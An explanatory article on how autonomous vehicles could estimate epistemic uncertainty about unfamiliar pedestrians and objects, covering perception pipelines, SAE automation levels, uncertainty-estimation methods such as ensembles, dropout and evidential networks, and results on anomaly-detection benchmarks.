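# Epistemic uncertainty and cautious driving: how autonomous vehicles can respond to unfamiliar pedestrians and objects

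## A person in costume or a blowing cloth: the problem and the argument for caution

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a car without continuous human control. Most such systems now rely on neural networks, programs that engineers train by adjusting their internal numbers until their outputs match the right answers for a very large number of recorded road scenes. No collection of scenes contains everything that can turn up on a street, so the car will eventually meet something its network was not trained on, such as a person in an odd costume or a load that has fallen off a lorry. The network will still produce an output.

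Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model has not learned, and suitable training data would reduce it. Several research groups have proposed that a car should estimate this uncertainty as it drives and respond cautiously when it is high, by slowing, stopping or getting help.

A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) along a residential street. An upright white shape is rippling in its lane, 45 metres ahead. It is either a person in a sheet or a loose cloth held up by the wind. The car's brakes act 0.5 seconds after its sensors register something. Comfortable braking slows the car at 3 m/s², and hard braking at 7 m/s². These figures are illustrative but not unusual for a town street.

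### From sensors to brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the traditional design as a chain of separate modules. The chain starts with the sensors. Waymo, a robotaxi company, explains what each kind contributes to its vehicles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Cameras give colour and meaning, such as the text on a sign. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust.

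The next stage is perception, in which a detector finds objects in the sensor data, draws a box around each and labels it, for example as a "pedestrian". A tracker links the boxes over time to work out each object's speed and direction. A prediction module then forecasts where each object will go over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a path and speed that avoid those forecast positions, and a controller turns that plan into steering, throttle and braking.

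The lidar can measure the white shape's distance, 45 metres, and its roughly human height, but it cannot detect what is under the fabric, so the label depends heavily on the camera images. If the detector outputs "pedestrian", the prediction module will allow for a step to the left or right and the planner will leave room. If the detector outputs nothing, neither module will account for the shape.

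McAllister, Gal and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), cite the first fatality involving an assisted driving system, which followed from an error of this kind. The system's perception component confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky, and the mistake passed on to motion planning.

Many developers have since moved away from separate modules. In an "end-to-end" system, as Nebot and Berrio Perez explain, engineers train the whole path from sensor data to driving commands as one problem. The term has broadened, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), to include systems that keep much of their internal structure but train the parts towards a common driving goal. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design in which learned components still produce an explicit list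 of objects and a separate layer checks every path the main model proposes. A vision-language model, which combines image analysis with broad general knowledge, helps with rare scenes such as a burning vehicle, though Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control.

These newer systems are trained on data that covers far more of the world, so Nebot and Berrio Perez expect them to cope better with novelty than the older modular systems. But they still depend on that data. The two also note that a system trained by copying human drivers stays weak on events that are rare in the recordings. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) still describe driving networks as prone to over-confident or incorrect predictions when the input is new.

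### Fixed class lists and unfamiliar objects

The dependence is easiest to see in a standard classifier, which has a list of classes fixed before training. For each input, the network scores every class on the list, then rescales the scores to add up to 1. Unless the list includes a class for "none of these", the whole of that 1 goes to the known classes, whatever the camera is pointing at. *Uncertainties we can rely on*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of a network trained only on dogs and domestic cats, which may well label a jaguar "domestic cat" with very high confidence because a jaguar looks much more like a cat than a dog. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right, even though the scores look like probabilities.

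A detector can also miss an object entirely. It discards every candidate box whose confidence falls below a set threshold, and its training rewards it for ignoring anything outside its known classes. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) explain in *FindMeIfYouCan* that a detector therefore tends to assign an unknown object to a known class or treat it as background. They ran a common detector, trained on a driving dataset, on photographs chosen to show things outside its categories. In one collection, 59% of the images produced no detection above the threshold. This shows that detecting nothing is a common outcome, but it does not estimate how often a car would miss something, because the images were general photographs and not road scenes.

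Real class lists can be short. In Waymo's public research dataset, each box is labelled as a vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or sign. A finer scheme for labelling image regions has 28 classes, including "bird", "construction cone" and the very broad "static" and "dynamic". Neither list has a class for sheets. The software in Waymo's cars may well use different lists.

An unfamiliar object, which research papers call "out-of-distribution", is one unlike those in the training data. The white shape could be unfamiliar because it is a loose cloth, which belongs to no class on the short list, or because it is a person in a sheet, who belongs to the class "pedestrian" but looks unlike nearly all the pedestrians in the training images. Fraunhofer warns that a network might fail to identify a person in a costume or an unusual pose as human. Errors can also endanger the people in the car. *Detecting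 What Matters* (Taha, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the software mistakes a heavy metal object in the middle of a lane for a piece of rubbish, so the car keeps going.

Uncertainty about the shape in the road is probably both epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and it shrinks as the model trains on more examples of the right kind. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input itself, so more training data would not remove it. McAllister and colleagues give the examples of an over-exposed photograph and a featureless wall. If the network has never processed an image of a person under a sheet, a few thousand suitable pictures might close that gap. But if the sheet hides the feet and the light is poor, even a network trained on those pictures could not determine from a single frame whether anyone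 is underneath. Formulas exist for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, and the distinction matters in practice because only the epistemic part indicates that the car has encountered something unfamiliar.

### What Levels 2, 3 and 4 require of a human

Part of the proposal is that the car should get help, and how much help it can count on depends on its level of automation. SAE International, an engineering body, defines the standard scale in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale runs from 0 to 5, and three of its levels matter here.

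- **Level 2.** The system steers and controls speed, but the human is still the driver. The driver must watch the road throughout and deal with whatever the system misses. If the white shape appears, the driver has to notice it and brake without any prompt. The supervised systems that Nebot and Berrio Perez call "L2++" belong here, even though they can carry out almost an entire trip.
- **Level 3.** The system does all the driving within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. The human may stop watching but must stay ready to respond when the system issues a request to intervene.
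- **Level 4.** Nobody in the car needs to supervise or respond. If the system cannot continue, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, on its own.

SAE International lists two occasions for a Level 3 car to request that the human take over: when it is about to leave its design domain, and when a failure affects its ability to drive. A strange shape on an ordinary street does not clearly fit either case. A designer who also wants the car to make this request when its model cannot reliably interpret what it detects would be adding a third trigger.

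Google learned early that human backup drivers can be unreliable. In 2012 it let employees use a self-driving feature on the motorway part of their commute and told them to pay attention at all times. Korosec (2015), in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids*, reports that the volunteers soon trusted the system and that video showed them distracted in many ways, including turning round to look for something on the back seat. Google abandoned shared driving and set out to build cars that would need no driver.

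### How the idea developed

In the same autumn as Korosec's article, Google invited employees to bring their children to its California headquarters in Halloween costumes and had the children stand and walk around its parked cars. IndustryWeek's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children* (2015) mentions what looked like a papier-mâché planet Jupiter with legs, and a child dressed as a Minecraft character in spray-painted cardboard boxes. The company's own account, Waymo's *Making sure our software won't get spooked by vampires* (2015), says the purpose was to give the cars extra practice at recognising children in odd outfits. It also says the cars drive more cautiously near any child, costumed or not, because children may dart into the road and parked cars easily hide them.

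The software has to detect a child before it can be cautious around one, so the rule doesn't help when a costume keeps the detector from recognizing the child. Google responded by collecting more examples, and Waymo (2026) has since extended this approach to simulated encounters with a car-sized tumbleweed and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

Two years after the costume session, McAllister and colleagues wanted unfamiliarity itself to make a vehicle cautious. They described epistemic uncertainty as a measure of "familiarity", or how close a new situation is to those the model has already encountered. They argued that each module should pass on a range of possible answers with probabilities instead of a single answer, so that the planner can account for plausible mistakes by earlier modules.

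They illustrated this with a car approaching a junction as an oncoming car prepares to turn across its path. The perception module detects the oncoming car but misses its flashing indicator and its position in the turning lane. If the prediction module receives this wrong result as certain, it doesn't predict the turn, and the cars collide. Passing on the uncertainty as well would keep the turn among the predicted possibilities, so the planner could drive more cautiously. For the white shape, the planner would receive something like "probably cloth, possibly a person, and unlike the training data" instead of "cloth".

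This case was hypothetical. McAllister and colleagues knew of no work at the time that included uncertainty about perception when predicting how other road users would move. They also recognized that a car designed only to avoid collisions would never move, so any planner has to balance safety against making progress. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, found that uncertainty estimates still rarely reach a car's planning or control software and are used mainly for diagnostics.

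The comparison with a human driver comes from *How AI Handles Uncertainty* (Davey, 2018), an interview with Brian Ziebart, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. A driver who sees an unknown object ahead might slow down, watch how other cars react and swerve if it is safe. Ziebart criticised statistical models because they tend to assume that future data will look like past data. In the interview's illustration, a detector trained on clear daytime images might recognise 80% of objects by day and 40% on a rainy night, yet be equally confident in both. Ziebart wanted systems to ask questions when they are unsure, but Davey makes an exception for cars because there is no time to ask a human about an object just ahead. On that view, the car has to start slowing by itself, even if help arrives later.

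By October 2019 Waymo was describing similar behaviour on public roads. It published camera footage from Arizona of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes and wrote that, when its system encounters such a group dancing on a corner, it recognises that "there is something strange going on and we proceed more cautiously". Waymo did not explain how the software detects strangeness, how much the cars slow down, or how often they do so unnecessarily. The statement is evidence that Waymo wanted this behaviour and believed its cars had it. It does not show whether the system used a measure of epistemic uncertainty, since a rule about crowds near the kerb could have produced the same caution.

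### The argument in five premises

The case for cautious driving under epistemic uncertainty rests on five premises:

1. **The system can measure its own ignorance.** While the car is moving, its software can compute a figure for epistemic uncertainty quickly enough for the planner to use.
2. **The measure rises for unfamiliar objects.** The figure is clearly higher for the rippling white shape than for an ordinary pedestrian or a parked van.
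3. **The measure can be tied to possible harm.** A peculiar mural beside the road may be as unfamiliar as the shape in the lane. The software can work out which of them could lead to someone getting hurt.
4. **Slowing is a good response at a bearable cost in false alarms.** Braking helps if there is a person under the sheet. The price of also braking for cloths, shadows and steam is one that passengers and following traffic can accept.
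5. **Where slowing is not enough, someone or something can take over.** This might be a driver inside the car, an assistant at a remote centre, or the car's own procedure for reaching a safe stop.

If all five hold, the car should start to slow for the white shape before identifying it. The argument's main attraction is that it requires a reliable warning that the input is unfamiliar to the model, which may be easier to build than a detector that recognises every costume.

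Some of these premises are more dangerous to get wrong than others. Suppose the network labels the person in the sheet "cloth" and the measured uncertainty stays low, which is known as a confident error. The car then continues at 50 km/h, however well designed its braking rule is, because nothing has triggered the rule or a request to a remote assistant. If the measured uncertainty instead rises too readily, the person in the sheet is no worse off, but passengers and the drivers behind have to cope with a car that brakes for harmless objects such as loose cloth.

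## Epistemic uncertainty: what it is and how a network estimates it

A car can respond cautiously to epistemic uncertainty only if its software can measure that uncertainty while the car is moving. A single network's class scores cannot provide this measure, because a score of 50% for "person" can reflect either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

Several methods detect this difference by comparing networks. If multiple networks fit the training data well but give different answers for the same new image, the training data did not determine the answer for that image.

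### Splitting the total into noise and disagreement

The usual calculation relies on entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread over the possible answers. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With two classes, entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when each has half.

Suppose the car runs several networks on one image. The predictive entropy is the entropy of their averaged probabilities, and it stands for the total uncertainty. It always splits exactly into two parts:

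predictive entropy = average entropy of the individual networks + mutual information

The average entropy is high when the individual networks are undecided, so researchers read it as aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information is the rest of the total uncertainty. It is zero if the networks all give the same probabilities and grows as their answers move apart, so researchers read it as epistemic uncertainty. The term comes from information theory, and here it means the average amount someone would learn about the label by finding out which network to believe.

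In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues trace this reading to Yarin Gal's work in 2016 and 2017. Gal also co-authored McAllister's 2017 proposal for cautious vehicles.

Take four networks choosing between "person" and "cloth" for the white shape. All figures after the first column are in bits.

| Probability of "person" from each network | Predictive entropy (total) | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
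|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

When the networks split two against two, their averaged probability is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. But each network gives its own answer a high probability, with an entropy of only 0.29 bits, and subtracting that from the total leaves 0.71 bits of disagreement. A planner that received only the total could not distinguish this case from one where all four networks output 50%. Training on more pictures of sheets, with and without people inside, should reduce the disagreement, while networks that all output 50% may need a better view of the shape.

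The bottom row shows the dangerous case if there is a person under the sheet. All four networks give 98% for cloth, so the total uncertainty is low and the disagreement is zero. They would give the same numbers if the shape were only a cloth, so no calculation from these numbers can reveal the error.

### Comparing several networks

Ideally, Bayesian statistics would determine which networks to compare. A trained network normally has one value for each of its internal numbers, or weights. The Bayesian calculation instead gives a probability to every possible setting of the weights, given the training data. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain that nobody can do this calculation exactly for a modern neural network. Engineers therefore use approximations, which lack the guarantee that comes with the exact calculation.

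An ensemble is the most direct substitute. Engineers train several networks, say five, on the same task, starting each from different random weights. The car runs all of them on every image and applies the entropy split to their outputs. Training pushes the members towards the same answers on images like the training data, but on other images they may agree or disagree. Rudner and Toner point out that several members can give the same incorrect answer, and that there is no way to verify that the mechanism works for a particular ensemble and input.

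Dropout gets a similar effect from one network. This training technique switches off a random selection of the network's units at every step so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally disable dropout after training, but to estimate uncertainty they leave it on and run the same image through the network perhaps 20 times. Each pass switches off a different random selection of units, which makes it a slightly different network. The software then applies the entropy split to the 20 outputs. McAllister and colleagues suggested dropout as a pragmatic way to approximate the Bayesian calculation, but warned that existing approximations could understate how much the answers ought to vary.

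### Estimating uncertainty in a single pass

Other methods need only one network and one pass. Feature-distance methods use the features, a list of numbers that a network computes from an image just before the class scores. Each image becomes a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and images of the same class tend to cluster. The Mahalanobis method fits a bell-shaped cloud to the training points of each class and measures how far a new image lies from the nearest cloud, allowing for how widely that cloud spreads in each direction. Density methods estimate how densely the training points are packed around the new one. An image of a white shape that lies far from every cloud would get a high novelty score, whichever label the network gave it.

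An uncertainty score based on distances between features depends on the network giving unusual things different features from familiar ones. Training shapes the features to separate the known classes, so a person in a sheet could have features typical of some harmless class, and the uncertainty score would be low. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) includes methods that constrain the network's layers so that distances between features better reflect differences between images.

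An evidential network outputs something like a tally of evidence for each class instead of a single set of probabilities. Tallies of 1 for "person" and 1 for "cloth" mean that the network has almost no evidence. Tallies of 50 and 50 mean strong evidence that images like this one show a person and a cloth equally often. Both give probabilities of 50%, so a standard classifier would give the same output for each. The tallies define a distribution over possible probabilities, called a Dirichlet distribution, which is wide for small tallies and narrow for large ones. The entropy split then has an exact formula, which gives mutual information of about 0.28 bits for tallies of 1 and 1, and under 0.01 bits for 50 and 50.

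Training the network to produce the right tallies is difficult because each training image has a label such as "person", but no label specifies how large the tallies should be. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) show in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that when a network learns from labels alone, the result depends on the training objective. Either many different sets of tallies fit equally well, or training drives the tallies upwards until the measured epistemic uncertainty almost disappears. Developers therefore add a penalty for low uncertainty. They choose the strength of this penalty themselves rather than learning it from the data, and it sets what Jürgens and colleagues call an "uncertainty budget".

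They also measured uncertainty directly on an artificial two-class problem. They drew 100 different training sets, trained an ordinary network on each, and recorded how much the networks' answers varied. The evidential networks' uncertainty estimates differed substantially from this variation. With the penalty in place, the mismatch was especially large where there was no training data, which is the region that matters for unfamiliar objects.

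Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found a related fault. They proved that a wide class of evidential methods trains the network towards a fixed target, regardless of how many examples it has. In their experiments, accuracy rose with more training data, but the estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant when, by the usual definition, it should have shrunk.

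Random-set networks, the type that Manchingal and colleagues tested in a racing car, give weight to sets of classes as well as to single classes. For the white shape, a network might put 0.1 on "person", 0.2 on "cloth" and 0.7 on the set "person or cloth". The network has not divided the 0.7 between the two classes, so the probability of a person could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. The width of that range is one measure of epistemic uncertainty. If the planner needs a single probability, the software can divide the 0.7 equally, which gives 0.45 for "person" and 0.55 for "cloth".

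The number of possible sets doubles with every class added. Two classes give three sets, but the 28 classes in Waymo's finer public labelling scheme would give more than 268 million, so a practical network has to use a selection of them. Manchingal and colleagues report that entropy rose more distinctly on ambiguous track images with a random-set network than with a standard or Bayesian one. However, that entropy is calculated from the probabilities of single classes, after the software has divided up the weight they share, so it does not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

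### What each method costs to run

| Method | Networks to train | Work for each camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | One per member, often about 5 | One full pass per member |
| Random dropout | 1 | One full pass per sample, perhaps 20 |
| Feature distance or density | 1 | One pass and a distance or density calculation |
| Evidential network | 1 | One pass |
| Random-set network | 1 | One pass, with an output for each selected set |

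Suppose one pass takes 20 milliseconds on the car's computer. Twenty dropout passes, one after another, take 0.4 seconds, most of the half-second delay between sensing and braking in the running example. At 50 km/h, the car travels 5.6 metres in those 0.4 seconds. A five-member ensemble takes 0.1 seconds, in which the car travels 1.4 metres. Running the passes in parallel saves time but needs several times the computing hardware.

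There are ways to reduce the computation required. Mucsányi and colleagues tested a "shallow ensemble", in which the members share most of their layers and differ only in a small final part. Shen and colleagues moved the extra computation from driving to training. They trained several networks on random portions of the data and then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their answers. The single network beat the older evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar images, and its epistemic estimate behaved as the definition requires. Speed is therefore not a serious obstacle to producing an estimate on a moving car, but it is harder to establish what that estimate means.

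### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way to attach a guarantee to a network's output, whatever the network. Instead of one label, it gives a set of labels that should include the correct one with a stated frequency, such as 95%. A larger set signals more uncertainty. The method works as follows:

1. Engineers hold back a collection of labelled images, the calibration data, from training.
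2. For each of these images, they calculate an error score: 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label.
3. They find the threshold that 95% of the error scores do not exceed, with a small correction for the size of the collection. Suppose it is 0.97.
4. On the road, the software keeps every label whose error score would be 0.97 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 3%.

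If the averaged output of the four networks in the earlier example doesn't clearly favor either label, the set contains both "person" and "cloth", and the planner has to allow for both. If all four networks give 98% for "cloth", "person" has only 2% and drops out of the set.

The 95% is an average over all images. If one object in ten thousand is a person in a sheet, the sets could omit "person" every time and still meet the target. The guarantee also assumes that images on the road come from the same source as the calibration images. Rudner and Toner give the example of a car trained on San Francisco's roads and then deployed in Boston in winter. Engineers chose the threshold so that the set would omit the correct label in about 5% of images without snow. On snowy roads the network makes different and probably larger errors, so the set might omit the correct label in 20% or 30% of images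 while the software still reports 95% coverage.

Rudner and Toner add that it is often impossible to detect when the assumption has failed. The assumption also fails in the situations where people most want a measure of uncertainty. Conformal prediction can therefore make a car's estimates more dependable on ordinary streets, but its guarantee does not cover kinds of objects absent from the calibration data.

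### The dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers disagree about whether the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is sound, partly because the boundary shifts with what someone knows or can measure. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which people normally treat as pure chance. Someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the uncertainty would then come from lack of knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on adjusting both estimates together, notes that engineers can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty by measuring something extra.

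The white shape fits this pattern. It may be impossible to tell from one frame whether anyone is inside, but a second later the wind may lift the sheet and show a pair of feet. The car can therefore respond to high aleatoric uncertainty in a single image by slowing down and collecting more images, rather than carrying on as before.

Definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict even for a single image. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) describes a case in which training has ruled out every model except two, one that gives an outcome a probability of 0% and one that gives it 100%. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between models, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of models still possible, it is close to its minimum, because only two remain. If it means distance from the training data, the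 example does not provide enough information to determine it.

Bickford Smith and colleagues think researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to mean too many different things. People usually want an epistemic figure to measure how much uncertainty would fall if the model could learn from unlimited further data. Mutual information only estimates that amount, using the model's own predictions in place of the data it has not yet received. They tested the estimate on statistical problems simple enough to solve exactly and found that it could be far off when there were few training examples. They would start instead from the decision at hand and the consequences of getting it wrong. They also want models checked against outside evidence, because a model's uncertainty describes its own beliefs, which may not match reality.

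#### Whether the two figures can be separated

Mucsányi and colleagues tested the separation in practice. They rebuilt 19 uncertainty methods and ran 18 of them on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. Twelve of the methods produce a spread of predictions that the entropy formula can split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. For each of the twelve, the researchers ranked the test images by each part and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was at least 0.78 for every method.

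Some overlap is inevitable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found that mutual information was often not the best way to use an ensemble. The shallow ensemble detected altered images better than the other methods that give a spread of predictions, but only with a different summary of its outputs. With the entropy split, it did no better than an ordinary classifier.

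A car's high "epistemic" figure for the white shape may therefore reflect poor light as much as unfamiliarity. Pairing two different methods looked more promising, since the Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary classifier's entropy had a correlation of only 0.15. The distance method detected altered images best, but it had been tuned on alterations of the same kind and strength, and it lost its lead when the researchers made the alterations one step stronger.

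#### Whether disagreement tracks ignorance

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that the standard formula and the standard definition can contradict each other. The proof uses an artificial problem in which all the training data comes from one region and gives no information about another. A driving equivalent would be a million recordings of ordinary streets that hold no information about people in sheets. The mutual information formula classes the resulting uncertainty as entirely epistemic, even though another million recordings of the same streets would not reduce it. One example from the right place could remove it. Young concludes that a single epistemic figure does not distinguish between a recommendation to collect more data and one to collect different data. Google's session with children in Halloween costumes was an attempt to collect different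 data.

Young also trained ensembles of eight small networks on a version of this problem where the correct epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits. The ensembles' disagreement averaged about 0.33 bits after 10 training steps and about 0.0005 bits after 30,000. The best available answer was a hedge between the possibilities, and every network had learned it. In the white shape example, all four networks would likewise give 50%, and the formula would attribute all the uncertainty to noise.

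The problem was tiny and artificial, and the proof of this collapse assumes that training leads every member to the same best answer. A car's ensemble, trained once on a fixed collection of images, is closer to another situation that Young analysed with a simple linear model. There the members kept disagreeing, but the amount depended on the size of the random starting weights. In both situations, the amount of disagreement depended on the training procedure and not on how much the networks had left to learn.

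*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) examines errors that all members of an ensemble share. On artificial data with almost no noise, an ensemble with a systematic bias overestimated aleatoric uncertainty and underestimated epistemic uncertainty, which is a milder form of confident error.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) offers a partial defence of ensembles. It separates the variation caused by randomness in training from the variation caused by which examples happened to be in the training set. Ensembles capture only the first kind, but this appeared to be the larger part across a range of tasks, which helps explain why ensembles often work well. The objection about bias remains, because an error shared by every member causes no variation of either kind.

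In reply to these criticisms, Sale and colleagues (2026), quoted in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), argue that the alleged failures are flaws in particular mathematical frameworks, not in the distinction itself. Alamri and colleagues defend the distinction differently, by deriving the measures from two choices that engineers have to make anyway, the model and the penalty for a wrong prediction. With the usual penalty for classifiers, their calculation produces the same average entropy and mutual information as before, plus a third term for the gap between the model's predictions and reality. When four networks all give 98% for cloth and the shape is a person, the error is in this third term, which a car on the road cannot compute because it does not have the true answer.

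### Ranking images with an imperfect measure

A planner may only need a measure that scores unfamiliar images higher than familiar ones, even if the figure is not correct in bits. It could compare the score for the white shape with scores from thousands of hours of ordinary driving and slow down if the new score is higher than 99.9% of them. Jürgens and colleagues show that evidential networks give unfaithful figures, but say that a relative measure is enough for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which probably explains why these networks do well at it. Shen and colleagues likewise consider such networks usable as novelty detectors.

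Mixing up the two kinds of uncertainty does not always matter. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, acknowledge that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that is forced to decide. A car 45 metres from the shape has to choose a speed in either case. The source matters more afterwards, when engineers decide which recordings to label and add to the training data, but even then a flawed measure can be useful. Bickford Smith and colleagues report tests in which choosing new training examples by mutual information gave better results than choosing them by total entropy, even though mutual information tended to be the worse estimate of what the model could still learn.

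Mucsányi and colleagues provide the best evidence that uncertainty rankings can stay reliable in difficult conditions. They corrupted the ImageNet test photographs more and more severely, until the classifier was right less than 25% of the time. Nearly all the uncertainty methods still ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones, almost as well as they had on clean photographs. On CIFAR-10, a smaller set of tiny images, the rankings got worse as accuracy fell, so the result may depend on training with a large and varied collection, which driving companies have.

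But the network still has a class for a corrupted photograph of a dog. The experiment did not test objects that belong to no known class, or people who look unlike any in the training data. Ranking objects by uncertainty also doesn't help when the networks are confidently wrong. If every network gives 98% for cloth, the person in the sheet ranks among the least uncertain objects on the street.

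## Recognising that an object is unlike the training data

The second premise is that the car's measure of ignorance is clearly higher for the white shape than for an ordinary pedestrian or a parked van. Researchers test this by checking whether objects missing from the training data get the highest scores in road scenes. The best camera-based detectors now do very well on several of these tests. But the objects are mostly animals, toys, furniture and debris, and hardly ever people. The leading detectors also mostly use something other than disagreement between networks.

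### From a novelty score to an alarm

Most of the tests use semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. The simplest novelty score for a pixel is 1 minus its highest class probability. If a pixel on the white shape gets 0.55 for "person", 0.30 for "building" and 0.15 for everything else, its score is 0.45. Other possible scores are the pixel's entropy, the mutual information from an ensemble, or a distance between features. The same calculations work for each point from a laser scanner.

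Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, combine several of these ideas:

1. Two large networks, already trained on general images, turn each small patch of the photograph into features.
2. A density model, trained on ordinary street scenes, estimates how common such features are within each of 19 known classes. A patch that resembles none of the classes gets a high novelty score.
3. The software puts the scores from three sets of features on the same scale and adds them.
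4. A separate model divides the image into shapes, and the software averages the score over each one. The white shape would then have one score instead of a speckled pattern.
5. The separate model also looks for road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky. The software gives those areas the lowest score in the image.

The last step removes false alarms caused by features such as a drawing on the road. It would also remove a correct alarm if the model misclassified the white shape as road or sky.

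The detector then compares each score with a threshold and raises an alarm for anything above it. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, described this design to Creighton (2018) in *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*. In his example, the alarm triggers a safety action chosen in advance, such as slowing down and pulling off the road. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar objects but also causes more false alarms.

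### Recall, average precision and false positives

Recall is the share of unfamiliar pixels that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that are in fact unfamiliar. As the threshold for flagging a pixel falls, recall rises towards 100% and precision usually drops. Average precision summarises this trade-off by averaging precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector achieves 100%, while one that scores pixels at random achieves roughly the percentage of pixels that are unfamiliar.

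The false-positive rate at 95% recall is a more practical measure. It is the share of familiar pixels wrongly flagged as unfamiliar when the threshold is set low enough to flag 95% of the unfamiliar ones, so a lower rate is better.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms, because unfamiliar objects fill so little of most scenes. *ReinSeg* (2026) reports that the validation part of a laser-scanner test has 193,879,969 points, of which 87,499 belong to unfamiliar objects, or about 45 points in a scan of 99,000. With a false-positive rate of 1% at 95% recall, each scan would produce about 42 correct alarms and 990 false ones.

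Counting pixels also hides missed objects, because a few large objects can account for most of the recall. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) therefore counted connected regions as well. The best detector they tested had an average precision of 85.5% on their photographs of unfamiliar objects, but it missed 85 of the 262 regions, even though an overlap of only about 25% counted as a detection.

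Both pixel measures depend on labels that show which pixels are unfamiliar. Testers need these labels to find the threshold that gives 95% recall, and a car on the road does not have them.

### Scores on road-scene tests

Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan are the main tests for cameras, and each has two parts. The laser-scanner test comes from *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025). The camera scores below are the best in a comparison in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026), and the two scores in a row can come from different detectors. The laser scores come from the best of five baseline methods that Nekrasov and colleagues tried.

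| Test | What it contains | Test size | Average precision | False-positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | Objects pasted into street photographs | 1,000 images | 97.97% | 0.04% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Real objects placed on roads | 275 images | 93.55% | 0.54% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Web photographs with unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene | 100 images | 96.59% | 1.98% |
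| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | Objects on the road ahead, mostly small | 327 images | 95.29% | 0.05% |
| STU | Laser scans, nearly all with objects placed on roads | 8,022 scans | 5.17% | 58.05% |

Delić and colleagues have since reported a new best result on the obstacle track. The method in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reaches an average precision of 92.83% on the anomaly track without retraining.

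A detector that does well on one test may do badly on another, so a developer cannot safely assume that its score will hold on a new street. In the comparison by Mu and colleagues, a detector called PixOOD had the best results on Lost and Found, with a false-positive rate of 0.54%, but its rate on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track was 54.33%. Their own detector had a rate of 0.04% on the pasted objects and 11.58% on Lost and Found.

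#### How measures of epistemic uncertainty performed

Chan and colleagues also tested an ensemble and random dropout, using mutual information as the novelty score. On the anomaly track, unfamiliar objects fill about 14% of the scored pixels, so random scores would give an average precision of about the same. The ensemble reached 17.7% and dropout 28.9%. Using an ordinary network's highest class probability as the score worked about as well as dropout, at 28.0%. On the obstacle track, the ordinary network reached 15.7%, compared with 3.7% for dropout and 1.1% for the ensemble.

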